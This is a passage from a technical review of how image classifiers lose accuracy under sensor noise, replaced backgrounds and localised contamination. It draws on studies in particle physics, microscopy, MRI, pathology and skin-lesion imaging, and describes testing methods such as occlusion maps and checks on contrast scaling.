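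Two other studies also favour recorded material. Govind, Oliveros and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Learning of Crystalline Defects from TEM images*, drew artificial crystal defects on computer-generated backgrounds and on backgrounds cut from real electron micrographs. They scored how well the length of each detected line matched the true length, with 1 as a perfect match. A network trained on generated backgrounds scored below 0.25 on real ones, while networks trained on real backgrounds scored above 0.6 on generated ones. *Weak-signal extraction enabled by deep-neural-network denoising of diffraction data* (2022) found that recorded noise was also better than artificial noise for training a network to clean X-ray images, even though the real noise was approximately Poisson and the artificial training set could be larger. Evidently, artificial noise can fit the distribution of single pixels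 well and still imitate the whole image poorly.

### The smartpixels classifier

Particle detectors are an unusually complete example, because engineers can estimate each noise source from the circuit design. The *smartpixels* project is developing a tiny classifier for the readout chip of a silicon pixel detector at the Large Hadron Collider. The collider produces more data than the detector can send out, so the chip should discard particles with low transverse momentum, the part of their momentum at right angles to the beam. These particles curve more in the detector's magnetic field and leave differently shaped clusters of charge.

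Shekar, Weiss and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness of the smartpixels classifier for different simulated sensor geometries*, tested the classifier on simulated particles, each of which deposits charge in an array of 21 by 13 pixels. The network receives only the particle's position and a profile of 13 values, each the total charge of 21 pixels. It has one hidden layer of 128 units and sorts particles into three classes: high momentum, low momentum with positive charge, and low momentum with negative charge.

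The noise budget has three parts, which Shekar and colleagues express in electrons:

- 12 for fluctuations in the amplifier's baseline
- 50 to 60 for differences in threshold between pixels
- 55 for the electronic noise of the sensor and its amplifier

With a middle term of 55, the total is √(12² + 55² + 55²), or about 79 electrons per pixel. The baseline adds almost nothing, since the total without it would be 78. Radiation damage raises the electronic noise to 65 electrons, and the team then uses a total of 90.

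The team adds this noise as an independent Gaussian value for each pixel. Summing 21 pixels raises the noise to 79 × √21, or about 360 electrons per profile value. If all 21 pixels shared the same error, it would be about 1,650 electrons. Ignoring every pixel below 400 electrons, as the team did in some tests, would remove nearly all the noise from empty pixels. The threshold differences are the weakest part of the model because on a real chip they would presumably stay the same from one particle to the next, so a particular chip could perform consistently better or worse than the simulated average.

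The main measure is signal efficiency, the share of high-momentum particles that the chip keeps. Without noise or damage, signal efficiency was 91.9% for the sensor planned for the CMS experiment, and the chip discarded 29.7% of all clusters. Shekar and colleagues then took networks trained on clean data and tested them at noise levels of up to 100 electrons, and performance fell considerably. Retraining with 100 electrons of noise brought signal efficiency to within 3 percentage points of its noise-free value and the share of discarded data to within 6 points.

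Radiation damage did more harm. It traps charge inside the silicon, changing both the shape of the clusters and the noise. With fixed weights, signal efficiency fell by about 30 to 60 percentage points. Retraining kept it within 7 points of the original for the project's baseline sensor, even at the highest dose. With damage and noise together, the retrained network stayed within 10 points. Shekar and colleagues conclude that the chip needs reprogrammable weights. If the weights were permanent, the large losses would be the relevant result, and the recovery after retraining would show only that the damaged signal still contained most of the information. The share of discarded data can also mislead on its own, since a failing network can discard a large share by rejecting nearly everything.

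A defective pixel was much less of a problem. The team trained a network with 80 electrons of noise and a threshold of 400, but no defective pixels, and then set one pixel at a time to zero. Performance stayed within 1% of normal without retraining. A zeroed pixel removes at most one of the 21 charges that contribute to a profile value, and that charge is often already zero. The result doesn't cover a network trained without noise or a pixel stuck at a high value, which could add a large false charge.

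### Noise that helps in training

Some evidence suggests that the exact noise model may hardly matter. Sytwu and colleagues trained networks to outline nanoparticles in images taken at 884 electrons per square ångström, and tested them at 884, 423 and 80. Although the camera's noise followed a scaled Poisson distribution, adding plain Gaussian noise to the training images improved accuracy at all three doses. With the right amount of added noise, the networks matched or beat those trained on real images taken at the lower doses.

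The best amount of Gaussian noise matched neither the contrast nor the noise statistics of the real low-dose images. Sytwu and colleagues could not tell whether the noise helped by imitating those images or by regularisation, that is, by discouraging a network from relying on accidental details of its training set. When they chose the noise level at random for each training image, as a developer who doesn't know the right level might, no network did well enough at the lowest dose.

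Larsen and colleagues found a similar mismatch with correlated noise. They trained one network on simulated images with a narrow range of blur close to their measurements, and another on a wider range that also included sharper detectors. The second network did better on real low-dose images, and even on new simulated images with blur from the first network's training range.

Noise added during training only has to help the network learn something useful, which developers can check by testing it on real images. Stress tests use artificial noise because real noisy images are scarce, so an inaccurate noise model often goes uncorrected and distorts the accuracy curve.

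In *Approaching the Inverse Neutron Scattering Problem with Neural Networks*, Luo, Williams and colleagues (2026) trained a network with Gaussian noise to estimate the magnetic interactions in a material from neutron measurements, rather than to classify images. Its average error was about 5% on new data with the same kind of noise, but rose to 17% when they simulated how a real instrument counts neutrons, with Poisson noise and limited energy resolution. Increasing the neutron count tenfold barely helped. Networks trained on the counting simulation had errors of only 2% to 4%, so the information needed for accurate estimates was still in the data. The simulation also changed how the inputs were extracted from the measurements, so the shape of the noise distribution may not explain the whole increase. Still, testing the first network only with Gaussian noise would have shown less than a third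 of the error that the counting simulation produced.

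## What background noise does to the classifier

Even when the noise model matches the instrument, the effect of noise on accuracy depends on the classifier. Two networks with similar accuracy on clean images can lose very different amounts of accuracy under the same noise, because they differ in how they respond to fine detail and how they rescale their internal values.

### The first layers

Consider a filter with the weights −1, 2, −1, which responds to thin vertical lines. On an evenly lit surface its output is zero. If each pixel has independent noise with a standard deviation of σ, the output varies with a standard deviation of

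σ √(Σ w²)

where w stands for the weights. That is 2.45σ here. A filter that averages three pixels, with weights of one third, reduces the noise to 0.58σ. Filters for fine detail therefore amplify noise, and filters for broad patterns suppress it.

Most convolutional networks then apply a function called ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. Because only the positive half of the noise remains, noise that averaged zero now averages about 0.4 times its original standard deviation. Later layers therefore receive a faint signal for "thin lines" from every part of the image, including the blank parts.

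*The Shape of Events* (2026) measures how noise affects accuracy by adding it to ImageNet photographs at one level of detail at a time. Noise near the finest detail the pixels can hold lowered an ordinary network's accuracy by 29.6 points, but lowered that of a version trained to rely more on edges by only 12.2. According to *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision* (2025), larger first-layer filters and smaller input images each reduce how much Gaussian or Poisson noise gets through. Someone choosing among frozen classifiers can use such differences to decide which to test first.

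### Stored normalisation statistics

Batch normalisation, the most common kind of normalisation layer in convolutional networks, rescales each filter's output x as

x̂ = γ (x − μ) / s + β

where μ and s are the stored mean and standard deviation, and γ and β are trained constants. With noisy images, μ and s no longer describe the values that arrive.

Suppose the thin-line filter's output had a standard deviation of 10 in training, and the images now contain noise with σ = 10. The noise adds variation with a standard deviation of 24.5 to the output, raising the total to √(10² + 24.5²) = 26.5. The network still divides by the stored training value of 10, so the next layer receives a signal with 2.65 times the spread it had in training. For a broad filter with a stored value of 40, the same noise raises the standard deviation only to 40.4. The noise therefore makes each feature less certain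 and also changes the balance between fine and coarse features.

Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness*, compared the batch normalization statistics for clean and noisy images in one layer of a ResNet-50. Two batches of different clean photographs had nearly the same mean and variance, but adding Gaussian noise shifted both. They then replaced the stored statistics throughout the network with new ones computed from 32 corrupted images, without changing the weights. Average accuracy over all 15 corruptions in ImageNet-C rose from 39.2% to 48.7%.

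Such test-time adaptation unfreezes the classifier, but it helps locate the cause of the lost accuracy. ResNet-50 classifies about 76% of clean photographs correctly, so outdated statistics account for roughly a quarter of the loss. Updating the statistics can't remove the noise. In the example above, it would return the thin-line filter's output to its usual strength, but six-sevenths of the output's variance would still be noise.

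Networks without batch normalisation can tolerate noise much better than networks with it. *Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability* (2019) compares two versions of VGG13, a small convolutional network. The version with batch normalisation was 1.3 points more accurate on clean images, but 26 to 28 points less accurate under Gaussian noise at severities 3 to 5. Under impulse (salt-and-pepper) noise, it was over 17 points less accurate at the two highest severities. Choosing between them by clean accuracy would therefore have meant picking the worse version for an instrument that produces noisy images.

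### How different images come to get the same answer

Noise strengthens the output of many early filters but often weakens the signal deeper in the network. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) gave increasingly rotated or noisy images to networks trained on handwritten digits and small photographs. As they did, the product of the weights and the incoming features in the later layers shrank relative to its size on training images.

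The weights in later layers respond to combinations of features that were common in training, and noisy images mostly produce other combinations. A layer computes Wφ + b, where φ is the incoming set of features, W is the weights and b is a set of constants called biases. As noise shrinks Wφ, b dominates the sum. Since b is the same for every image, the layer's output for a noisy photograph of a car is almost the same as for a noisy photograph of a frog.

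Kang and colleagues found that this common output was often close to the best guess a network could make without seeing the image, which is to give each class a probability equal to its frequency in the training data. They found this across eight datasets and several kinds of network, but not for adversarial attacks.

A classifier's most common output under noise isn't always a cautious one. In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) tested ResNet-152 on 16 broad categories, such as dog, car and bottle. Under strong noise, it classified almost every image as a bottle. They calculated each category's confidence by adding up the confidences of the ImageNet classes in it. ImageNet has over a hundred breeds of dog, so a network that spread its confidence evenly over all classes would have favoured "dog" rather than "bottle". Under a different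 distortion, which scrambles the positions of an image's wave patterns, the network mostly chose "dog" or "bird". A classifier with such a bias towards "rod" would look almost perfect on a noisy test set full of rods.

### What clipping does to strong noise

On a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), clipping changes Gaussian noise on a mid-grey pixel of 0.5 as follows:

| Nominal noise σ | Chance of becoming pure black or white | Actual standard deviation |
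|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | almost none | 0.10 |
| 0.25 | 5% | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | 32% | 0.36 |
| 1.0 | 62% | 0.43 |

Strong Gaussian noise comes to resemble salt-and-pepper noise, which also turns random pixels black or white. But salt-and-pepper noise replaces pixels regardless of their brightness, while under Gaussian noise a pixel's chance of turning white depends on how bright it was, so the noisy pixels still carry some information about the picture. At σ = 1, a light grey pixel of 0.7 has a 38% chance of turning white, and a dark grey one of 0.3 has a 24% chance.

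Clipping also distorts the severity scale. Raising σ from 0.25 to 1 nominally makes the noise four times as strong, but its actual standard deviation doesn't even double. If accuracy flattens at high σ, the reason may only be that the noise has stopped growing.

Lowering an image's contrast before adding noise reduces clipping at black and white. For this reason, Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2022), in *SATBench*, reduced the contrast of greyscale photographs to 20% before adding Gaussian noise. If the reduction is centred on mid-grey, all pixels then lie between 0.4 and 0.6, and noise with σ = 0.1 almost never pushes them to black or white. Relative to the image's contrast, this noise is as strong as noise with σ = 0.5 at full contrast. Geirhos and colleagues similarly reduced contrast to 30% before adding uniform noise, in which all values within fixed limits are equally likely.

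Low contrast can cause errors by itself, so the baseline has to be accuracy on low-contrast images without noise. The method suits experiments that compare types of noise. To imitate a particular camera that saturates, the tester should keep the original contrast and the clipping.

### Why tolerance of one noise doesn't carry over

Geirhos and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks from scratch, each on one kind of image distortion, then tested them on the others. Each network outperformed people on the distortion it had trained on. But a network trained on salt-and-pepper noise did little better than chance on uniform noise, and vice versa, although people recognize images about equally well under both.

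Training on more distortions didn't solve the problem. Two networks were each trained on every distortion except one of these two noises. Each did well on the eight distortions in its training but got only 11 to 14% right on the noise left out. Chance was about 6%, and a network trained on that noise scored above 70%. The training also included low-contrast images, so unfamiliar contrast can't explain the failure on uniform noise.

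*Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness* (2026) reports some transfer between corruptions with a different method, which injects noise inside the network instead of into its training images. The noise imitates how a particular corruption disturbs the network's internal values. Noise modeled on one corruption gave limited protection against others that add noise or change brightness, and transfer was strongest between Gaussian and impulse noise. Clipping may be part of the reason, since it makes strong Gaussian noise more like impulse noise.

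Different networks can also rank the same noises differently. *HOLE* (2025) reports these accuracies, in per cent, on CIFAR-10 photographs:

| Noise | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.5 | 96.0 |
| Gaussian | 63.0 | 91.5 |
| Speckle | 59.0 | 94.5 |
| Salt-and-pepper | 10.0 | 62.0 |
| Poisson | 10.0 | 89.5 |

CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so a network that gave every image the same label would score 10.0%. Speckle noise harmed the ResNet-50 more than Gaussian noise did, but it harmed the transformer less.

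The table can't show which type of noise is worse in general, because each was tested at only one strength and the strengths weren't matched. The Poisson result is especially hard to interpret. The published formula draws each pixel from a Poisson distribution with mean λx, where x is the pixel's original brightness, so it also multiplies the average brightness by λ. Unless the code divides by λ afterwards, the change in brightness may have caused much of the collapse. Testing the classifier on noise-free images with the same change in brightness would show whether it did.

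### A network for tunnelling-microscope images

A scanning tunnelling microscope maps how easily electrons pass between a sharp tip and a surface. In *Prediction of the Hubbard U parameter from scanning tunneling microscopy images*, Tanksale and Stauber (2026) trained a small convolutional network to estimate U from such maps of twisted bilayer graphene, which is two stacked sheets of carbon atoms. U is the extra energy needed to put two electrons on the same atom. The network outputs a number in electronvolts (eV), not a class.

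Tanksale and Stauber simulated all the images. They calculated 600 maps for U = 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 eV and used a Fourier transform to turn each map into a pattern of bright peaks. They trained the network on 80% of the images and tested it on the rest. A further 66 images had values of U that didn't occur in training. The patterns for different values of U look identical to the eye, and their average images have a cosine similarity of at least 0.9998, where 1 means the same pattern. The network therefore has to rely on tiny differences in brightness.

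The team made four versions of the images:

- *clean*, straight from the simulation
- *mild*, with weak Gaussian noise, small changes in overall brightness, slight directional blur and faint scan lines
- *symmetry-breaking*, with a small geometric strain
- *noisy*, with stronger noise, blur, brightness changes and scan lines

The strain moves each point r to

r′ = [1 + s, s/2; s/2, 1 − s] r

with s chosen at random between 0 and 0.015. Even the largest strain moves the middle of an edge by only about two pixels in a 256-pixel image.

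They scored the predictions by R², which compares the squared errors with those from always guessing the average:

R² = 1 − Σ(U_i − Û_i)² / Σ(U_i − Ū)²

Here U_i is the true value for image i, Û_i is the prediction and Ū is the average true value. A perfect network scores 1, always guessing the average scores 0, and anything worse is negative. The network trained only on clean images scored as follows:

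| Test images | Average error (eV) | R² | R² at new values of U |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.11 | 0.988 | 0.860 |
| Mild | 3.04 | −4.39 | −4.68 |
| Symmetry-breaking | 2.65 | −2.94 | −5.54 |
| Noisy | 1.09 | 0.157 | −6.22 |

Always answering 2.5 eV would give an average error of 1.5 eV if the six values of U are equally common. The network's error on the mild images was about twice that, even though those images still contained information about U. A linear regression trained on the same clean images kept an R² of 0.771 on the mild set, and the convolutional network reached 0.950 there after training on mild images.

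The mild set combines four changes, so it isn't clear how much of the collapse came from noise. The preprocessing may have contributed, because it standardises every image with the mean and variance of the training set and so doesn't remove changes in overall brightness. The strain set isolates its cause better. The network ends in fully connected layers with separate weights for each position, so moving a narrow peak by a pixel or two may be enough to cause errors. The linear regression, which also has a fixed weight for each position, did far worse on strained images, with an R² of −42.8.

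The noisy images harmed the classifier less than the mild ones on the standard test set, but more at new values of U. The mild and noisy sets therefore also don't represent two levels of severity on a single scale.

Tanksale and Stauber tested no experimental images, so their results show that the network is fragile under simulated disturbances, not how it would perform with a real microscope. An R² also can't be converted into a classification accuracy, because every small shift changes a predicted number, but a class label changes only when another class gets the top score. Still, if the network had to choose among the six values used in training, errors of 3 eV would put an image three steps from the right value.

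Another network for simulated tunnelling-microscope maps performed much better with noise. Paul, Ma and Nuckolls (2025), in *Reconstructing the Hamiltonian from the local density of states using neural networks*, trained it to reconstruct the energy landscape the electrons move through. On clean maps its squared error was about 0.005, on a scale where always guessing the average gives 1. The error stayed below 0.1 with noise that neighbouring pixels share, at 20% of the strength of the map's own variation, even though the network had trained without noise. The landscape leaves large, visible marks on the map, whereas U barely changes the image. Paul and colleagues also standardise each map by its own mean and spread, which cancels changes in overall brightness. They didn't test experimental images either.

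### Two brain-scan models that exchanged rank

A classifier that does better than another on clean images can do worse in strong noise. In *Spectral Vision Transformer for Efficient Tokenization with Limited Data*, Roberts, John and colleagues (2026) compared two models that predict a person's sex from a brain MRI scan. One was a convolutional network trained first on scans from UK Biobank, a large health study, and then on a set of 566 scans. The other, a spectral transformer, was trained only on those 566.

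Both models were trained on clean scans, and the team added Rician noise only to the test scans. The scores are areas under the curve (AUC). AUC is the probability that a model correctly ranks a random pair of scans, one from each sex, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Signal-to-noise ratio | Convolutional network | Spectral transformer |
|---|---|---|
| No added noise | 0.991 | 0.931 |
| 9 | 0.991 | 0.932 |
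| 4 | 0.986 | 0.930 |
| 1 | 0.479 | 0.883 |
| 1/4 | 0.308 | 0.795 |
| 1/9 | 0.454 | 0.747 |

The spectral transformer starts by measuring how strongly the whole scan matches each of 64 fixed patterns, rather than by applying small local filters. Each match is a weighted sum over nearly 900,000 points, so independent noise largely averages out while a broad difference in anatomy adds up. This probably explains why the model still works at a ratio of 1/4, where the point-by-point correlation between the noisy and clean scans is only 0.04. The advantage might shrink on a scanner with correlated noise.

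Roberts and colleagues don't isolate the cause of the convolutional network's failure. Its results at a ratio of 1 also varied much more across the five data splits than the transformer's, with a standard deviation of 0.242 compared with 0.008.

The convolutional network is clearly the better choice for scans with a ratio of 4 or more. The curves cross somewhere between 4 and 1, where the study has no measurements, so a hospital choosing between the two should add test points in that range if its scans ever get that noisy. It should ignore the results at 1/9, because little of the brain is visible below a ratio of 1.

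### Replaced backgrounds

"Background noise" can also mean a busy or unfamiliar scene behind an object. Unlike random noise, which damages the object's own pixels, a new background changes only the context around the object.

In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) placed objects cut out of ImageNet photographs on black, white or noise-filled backgrounds and tested 35 models. Accuracy fell by about 12 to 16 points. The drop was similar for all three backgrounds, so noise did about as much harm as a blank surface, presumably because both remove the context.

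The opposite test removes the object and fills in the gap to measure how much the models learn from context. Choosing from 1,000 classes, six representative models correctly named the missing object in 13.3% of cases on average. About a quarter of their wrong answers were among the 25 classes most similar to the right one.

Bersch and colleagues then pasted objects into scenes from other classes. They measured how different two classes are by comparing the weights that ten trained classifiers use to recognise them. Accuracy fell by another 9 to 19 points from the most similar scenes to the most dissimilar, and it fell for all 35 models. Some scenes, more often human environments than natural ones, had the opposite effect. Distances based on word meanings gave differently shaped curves, so the result also depends on how difference is measured.

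In some of the pictures that one transformer misclassified, many of the image patches still pointed to the right object. The network lost this evidence when it combined the patches into a single answer. The correct class was among the network's top five predictions in 98.7% of these cases.

Cutting out an object and pasting it onto a new background can itself cause errors, so a background test needs a control. In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) controlled for this by also pasting objects onto backgrounds from other images of the same class. A ResNet-50 correctly classified 96.2% of the original images, 82.3% of those with a same-class background and 76.3% of those with a random one. The effect of misleading context is the 6-point difference between the two pasted sets, not the full 19.9-point drop from the originals. Across the ImageNet-trained networks they tested,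 this difference ranged from 6 to 14 points.

Xiao and colleagues also estimate that for about 35% of images, the network classifies the original correctly but misclassifies the object when it is pasted onto a random background. Some of these errors come from the pasting itself, so the figure probably overstates how much the network relies on the background.

Textured backgrounds can do far more harm than plain ones. Sehwag, Oak and colleagues (2020), in *Time for a Background Check!*, found that accuracy on VOC12, another collection of photographs, fell from 95% to 75% with white backgrounds and to 46% with textured ones. Both remove the original context, but a texture also adds edges and patterns that the filters respond to. Across 32 networks tested on ImageNet, the more accurate ones were better at guessing the class from the background alone, yet they lost less accuracy when the background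 changed. A tester therefore has to measure separately how much a network relies on context and how much accuracy it loses without it.

The nanoparticle laboratory could do this with its own film by cutting out particles, pasting them onto empty areas from the same session and then onto empty areas from the dirtier film, and comparing the two accuracies. It should also run the classifier on empty film. If the classifier labels most empty areas from one session "rod" and most from another "cube", it has probably learned to recognise the session as well as the particle.

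## Localised contamination

Dust, scratches, stray cells and particle tracks can ruin a small part of an image while leaving the rest untouched. Their effect on a classifier depends on where they fall and what they look like, so a test that varies severity along a single axis can make the same classifier seem robust or fragile.

### Area, position, brightness, shape and number

Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1, and a flake of dirt changes every pixel by 0.5 in a square of 45 by 45 pixels. That is 4% of a 224-pixel image. The root-mean-square size of the disturbance is

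amplitude × √(share of the image) = 0.5 × √0.04 = 0.1

which is also the size of Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1 in every pixel. Both disturbances give a PSNR of 20 decibels, and so would a faint stain of amplitude 0.2 over a quarter of the image. But the noise weakens all the evidence a little, while the flake either covers the detail that tells a rod from a sphere or misses it.

A flake in a random position usually misses any given small detail in the image. If the detail is 20 pixels across and lies near the middle of the image, the flake covers all of it about 2% of the time and touches it 13% of the time. Average accuracy over random positions can therefore stay high even if the classifier fails whenever the flake hits the detail.

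A useful description of contamination gives its area, its position relative to the object, its brightness, its shape and the number of pieces. Brightness includes how the contamination combines with the image underneath. If x is the clean pixel value and y the contaminated one, then

opaque dirt: y = c

a partly transparent film: y = t x, with t between 0 and 1

a particle track or satellite streak: y = x + c

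where c is the contaminant's own brightness. A zeroed pixel, which hardly affected the smartpixels classifier, is probably a much milder fault than one stuck at full brightness.

The shape of a contaminating mark includes how sharp its edges are. Dust on a lens casts a soft shadow, but a cosmic ray strikes the sensor directly, so a telescope's optics don't blur the mark it leaves. *Cosmic Ray Detection and Rejection for CSST* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2025), a study for a planned Chinese space telescope, describes sharp-edged marks that range from points a few pixels wide to tracks nearly a hundred pixels long.

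Testing four levels of each of the five properties would require 1,024 combinations. It's more practical to measure some real contamination first, then start from typical values and vary one property at a time. Combinations can be tested only where they are likely to matter, such as area with position. Accuracy for each number of pieces can then be used to estimate accuracy in actual use. For example, if flakes fall at random at an average of one per two images, 61% of images have none, 30% have one and 9% have more. If accuracy in these groups is 96%, 88% and 78%, the expected overall accuracy is about 92%.

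### Position maps

To find where a patch does harm, the tester slides it across the image in steps and runs the classifier at each position. The correct class's lead, meaning its score minus the highest other score, is the most informative quantity to record. A 45-pixel patch moving in steps of 16 pixels has 12 positions across and 12 down, which takes 144 runs per image. Low values on the resulting map mark the areas the classifier's answer depends on. Researchers also use this procedure, called occlusion sensitivity, to explain a classifier's decisions.

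For a rod, the lead would probably fall when the patch covers one end. It might fall further when the patch covers the middle and leaves two blobs that look like spheres. If it falls just as much when the patch lies on empty film, covering part of the rod isn't the cause.

The map also gives an average and a worst case. If an image fails at 8 of the 144 stops, randomly falling dirt of that size will cause an error about 6% of the time. A user with a speck stuck to the lens needs the result for that position instead.

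A small patch can miss evidence that appears twice in an image. If either end of a rod is enough to identify it, covering one end at a time has no effect, and only a larger patch or a pair of patches will show that the classifier needs at least one end. Errors at patch positions that hide the whole particle don't count against the classifier, since nobody could identify the particle there. The tester has to align maps from several images on the object before averaging them.

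Yu and colleagues varied the distance of cosmic-ray hits from the object instead of making a full map. For each detector, they took four stars or galaxies that differed in brightness by a factor of up to about 250, and added 100 hits of various strengths at 0 to 15 pixels from the centre. They had to add the hits artificially because real ones rarely land on the centre of a star or galaxy. They measured errors in brightness after repairing the image, but the same design would work for a classifier.

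In *Quality control stress test for deep learning-based diagnostic model in digital pathology*, Schömig-Markiefka, Pryalukhin and colleagues (2021) tested a frozen network that sorts squares of prostate tissue, about 150 micrometres wide, into tumour, benign glands and other benign tissue. They cut real contaminants (dark spots, threads, stray surface cells and a drop of grease) out of ordinary slides and laid them at random over 120,000 squares from each of six image sets.

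Threads lowered the F1 score from 1.0 to as little as 0.92, partly because the overlay included the blur that a real thread causes around itself. The transparent grease drop lowered the score to just under 0.98. Dark spots did more harm when they were larger or more numerous. The starting score was 1.0 because the team kept only squares that the network had classified correctly, so the score could only fall. In an unselected set, contamination would also correct a few wrong classifications.

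One of the six image sets came from the network's own training images, and the network tolerated every disturbance better on that set than on the others, so a tester who reuses training images will overestimate tolerance. Under several disturbances, including stray cells, benign tissue next to a tumour produced up to four times as many false alarms as other benign tissue. The network had given this tissue a slightly higher tumour probability before any contamination, so a smaller increase was enough to cause a false alarm.

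### Hidden evidence and false evidence

A patch that covers part of an object hides evidence and may also add evidence for another class. Schömig-Markiefka and colleagues concluded from heat maps that their overlays mainly hid existing features. But the heat maps they published for these overlays come from one tumour square. A heat map also shows only which areas influenced the classifier's answer, not what the answer would have been without them.

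A more direct test is to cover the same pixels in two copies of an image, with a neutral patch in one and a realistic contaminant in the other. The neutral patch should match the surrounding background and have soft edges, because early filters respond to a sharp grey square. Suppose the nanoparticle classifier gets 96% right on clean images, 91% with neutral patches and 79% with flakes of the same outline. Hiding part of the particle then accounts for about 5 points, and the flake's appearance for another 12. A further check is to put the flake on empty film beside the particle, where it hides nothing.

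*Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019) reports a physical version of this check, on a melanoma classifier with approval as a medical device in Europe. Researchers photographed 130 skin lesions with and without violet surgical marker on the skin, then cropped the marker out of the pictures:

| Images | Benign lesions judged benign (of 107) | Melanomas detected (of 23) | AUC |
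|---|---|---|---|
| Unmarked | 90 (84.1%) | 22 | 0.969 |
| Marked | 49 (45.8%) | 23 | 0.922 |
| Cropped | 104 (97.2%) | 23 | 0.993 |

The marker left the lesions visible but caused 41 more false alarms, as expected if the classifier treated it as a sign of melanoma. The study suggests that markings were common in the melanoma photographs used for training. The marker's effect is the 38-point difference between marked and unmarked images. The 51-point difference between marked and cropped images also includes the effect of cropping, which evidently helps by itself, because cropped images gave better results than unmarked ones. The marker raised the classifier's scores, so the device's fixed threshold no longer suited them, but AUC hardly fell because the classifier still ranked most melanomas above most benign lesions.

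*Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals* (Rahman, Islam and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of seven such artefacts, which found that current methods don't remove this kind of bias from skin-lesion models.

A network can also learn contamination that always appears in the same place. Many images in HAM10000, a widely used skin image dataset, have a ruler in the upper right corner, and *CAMEO* (2026) found that heat maps consistently highlighted it. The paper also describes earlier experiments in which skin classifiers stayed accurate after researchers removed the lesion, so something around the lesion must have indicated the class.

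Pathology slides can contain false evidence even when none of the real evidence is hidden. Tissue from one patient sometimes ends up on another patient's slide, for example from a dirty tool or water bath. In *Tissue contamination challenges the credibility of machine learning models* (2023), Irmakci, Nateghi and colleagues tested four networks that each give one answer for a whole slide. The software cuts the slide into small squares, turns each square into a list of features, and averages the features using learned weights called attention. The team contaminated slides by adding squares of foreign tissue, leaving all the patient's squares in place.

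A network for detecting prostate cancer gave 20 false alarms in 314 cancer-free cases. With ten squares of bladder tissue for every hundred of prostate, it gave about 51, and with equal amounts of each it gave 197. The bladder tissue came from a low-grade tumour, which may explain why the network classified it as cancer, but a pathologist would recognise that it didn't belong in a prostate sample.

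Contamination with bladder, small bowel or fallopian tube tissue caused false alarms in a network that detects a disorder of the placenta's blood vessels, while contamination with blood, umbilical cord or prostate tissue caused missed cases. Adding 1% prostate tissue lowered balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for healthy and diseased cases, from 0.74 to 0.69. At 10%, balanced accuracy was close to chance.

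Some of these failures barely affected summary scores. A third network classifies visible damage in the placenta. With 20% added blood, it misclassified about 26 slides as clots, up from 4, yet balanced accuracy fell only from 0.894 to 0.891. In a network that estimates the length of a pregnancy, adding 30% bladder tissue raised the average error from 1.66 to 6.87 weeks but lowered R² only from 0.75 to 0.72. R² changed little because the added tissue shifted all the estimates in the same direction, and this version of R² mainly reflects their order.

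Irmakci and colleagues used one slide for each foreign tissue. They repeated the experiments with ten random selections of squares, but this measures only the variation within each slide. Another bladder sample could do more or less harm.

### Effects on the whole image

Foreign tissue also reduces the influence of the patient's own tissue, because the attention weights add up to one. If ten foreign squares are added to a hundred patient squares and each gets average attention, the foreign squares receive 9% of the total. If each gets twice as much as a patient square, as prostate tissue did in the pregnancy network, they receive 17%. But attention alone doesn't predict errors, since umbilical cord also got a lot of attention in that network and didn't make its estimates noticeably worse. These networks can't indicate that some squares are defective, as *Reliable Benchmarking of Artifact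 Detection in Computational Pathology* (2026) points out.

Automatic contrast scaling has a similar effect before the image even reaches the network. Many pipelines rescale each image by its own darkest and brightest pixels:

x′ = (x − min) / (max − min)

A bright speck then darkens everything else, wherever it lands, as in the earlier example of a single faulty pixel.

Some pipelines avoid this by treating the brightest 0.5% of pixels as white, which is 20 pixels in a 64 by 64 image. Yu and colleagues cite an average of about 7 pixels for a cosmic-ray hit on the Hubble Space Telescope. Two average hits cover 14 pixels and do little harm, but a third brings the total to 21, so the white point falls on a cosmic ray. In images from the European telescope Euclid, cosmic rays cover 2.05% of pixels on average and up to 5% in places, which would be far too many for this method.

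Scaling by the mean and standard deviation is less sensitive to a few extreme pixels. The flake from the first example would raise an image's standard deviation from 0.2 to about 0.22, so the rest of the image would lose a tenth of its contrast.

To measure the effect of scaling, the tester processes each contaminated image twice. One version uses the image's own limits, as the pipeline normally does. The other uses the limits of the clean original and clips anything brighter than white. The contamination is the same in both, so any difference in accuracy comes from the scaling. The tester can also apply the contaminated image's limits to the clean original, which then has the scaling error but no contamination. Both checks change the preprocessing, so they help explain a failure but don't measure the frozen classifier's accuracy.

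A customer who rents a model can't control how it scales images, but can test the scaling by adding a small bright dot in a corner, far from the object. If the prediction changes with a very bright dot but not with a dimmer one, scaling is the likely cause. On a position map, a scaling problem lowers the top class's lead by a similar amount at every position.

Yu and colleagues added cosmic rays before rescaling the images, so their images include the effect of scaling. They took the cosmic rays from calibrated images because calibration changes pixel values, and cosmic rays from raw images wouldn't have matched the rest of the picture.

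Parisot and Jaziri (2025), in *Detecting streaks in smart telescopes images with Deep Learning*, brightened small pieces of telescope images, then drew random lines on half of them to imitate satellite streaks. Real streaks are already present when the software adjusts the brightness, so lines drawn afterwards can't reproduce any effect the streaks have on the rest of the image. A ResNet-50 trained on these pieces found 80.5% of the drawn streaks and gave a false alarm on 5% of the pieces without one.

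The team then searched 50,068 real images. The network's pipeline flagged 25 of them, while a rule-based program flagged between 404 and 8,704, depending on its settings. Nobody had counted the real streaks, so the error rates are unknown. The program also flagged stars smeared by poor tracking, which explains some of its higher counts.

### Blank squares and real contaminants

The simplest contamination test covers part of the image with a blank square. The square's area and position can be set exactly and anyone can reproduce it, so it works well for position maps. But few real contaminants look like a blank square, and many classifiers have already been trained on images that contain one.

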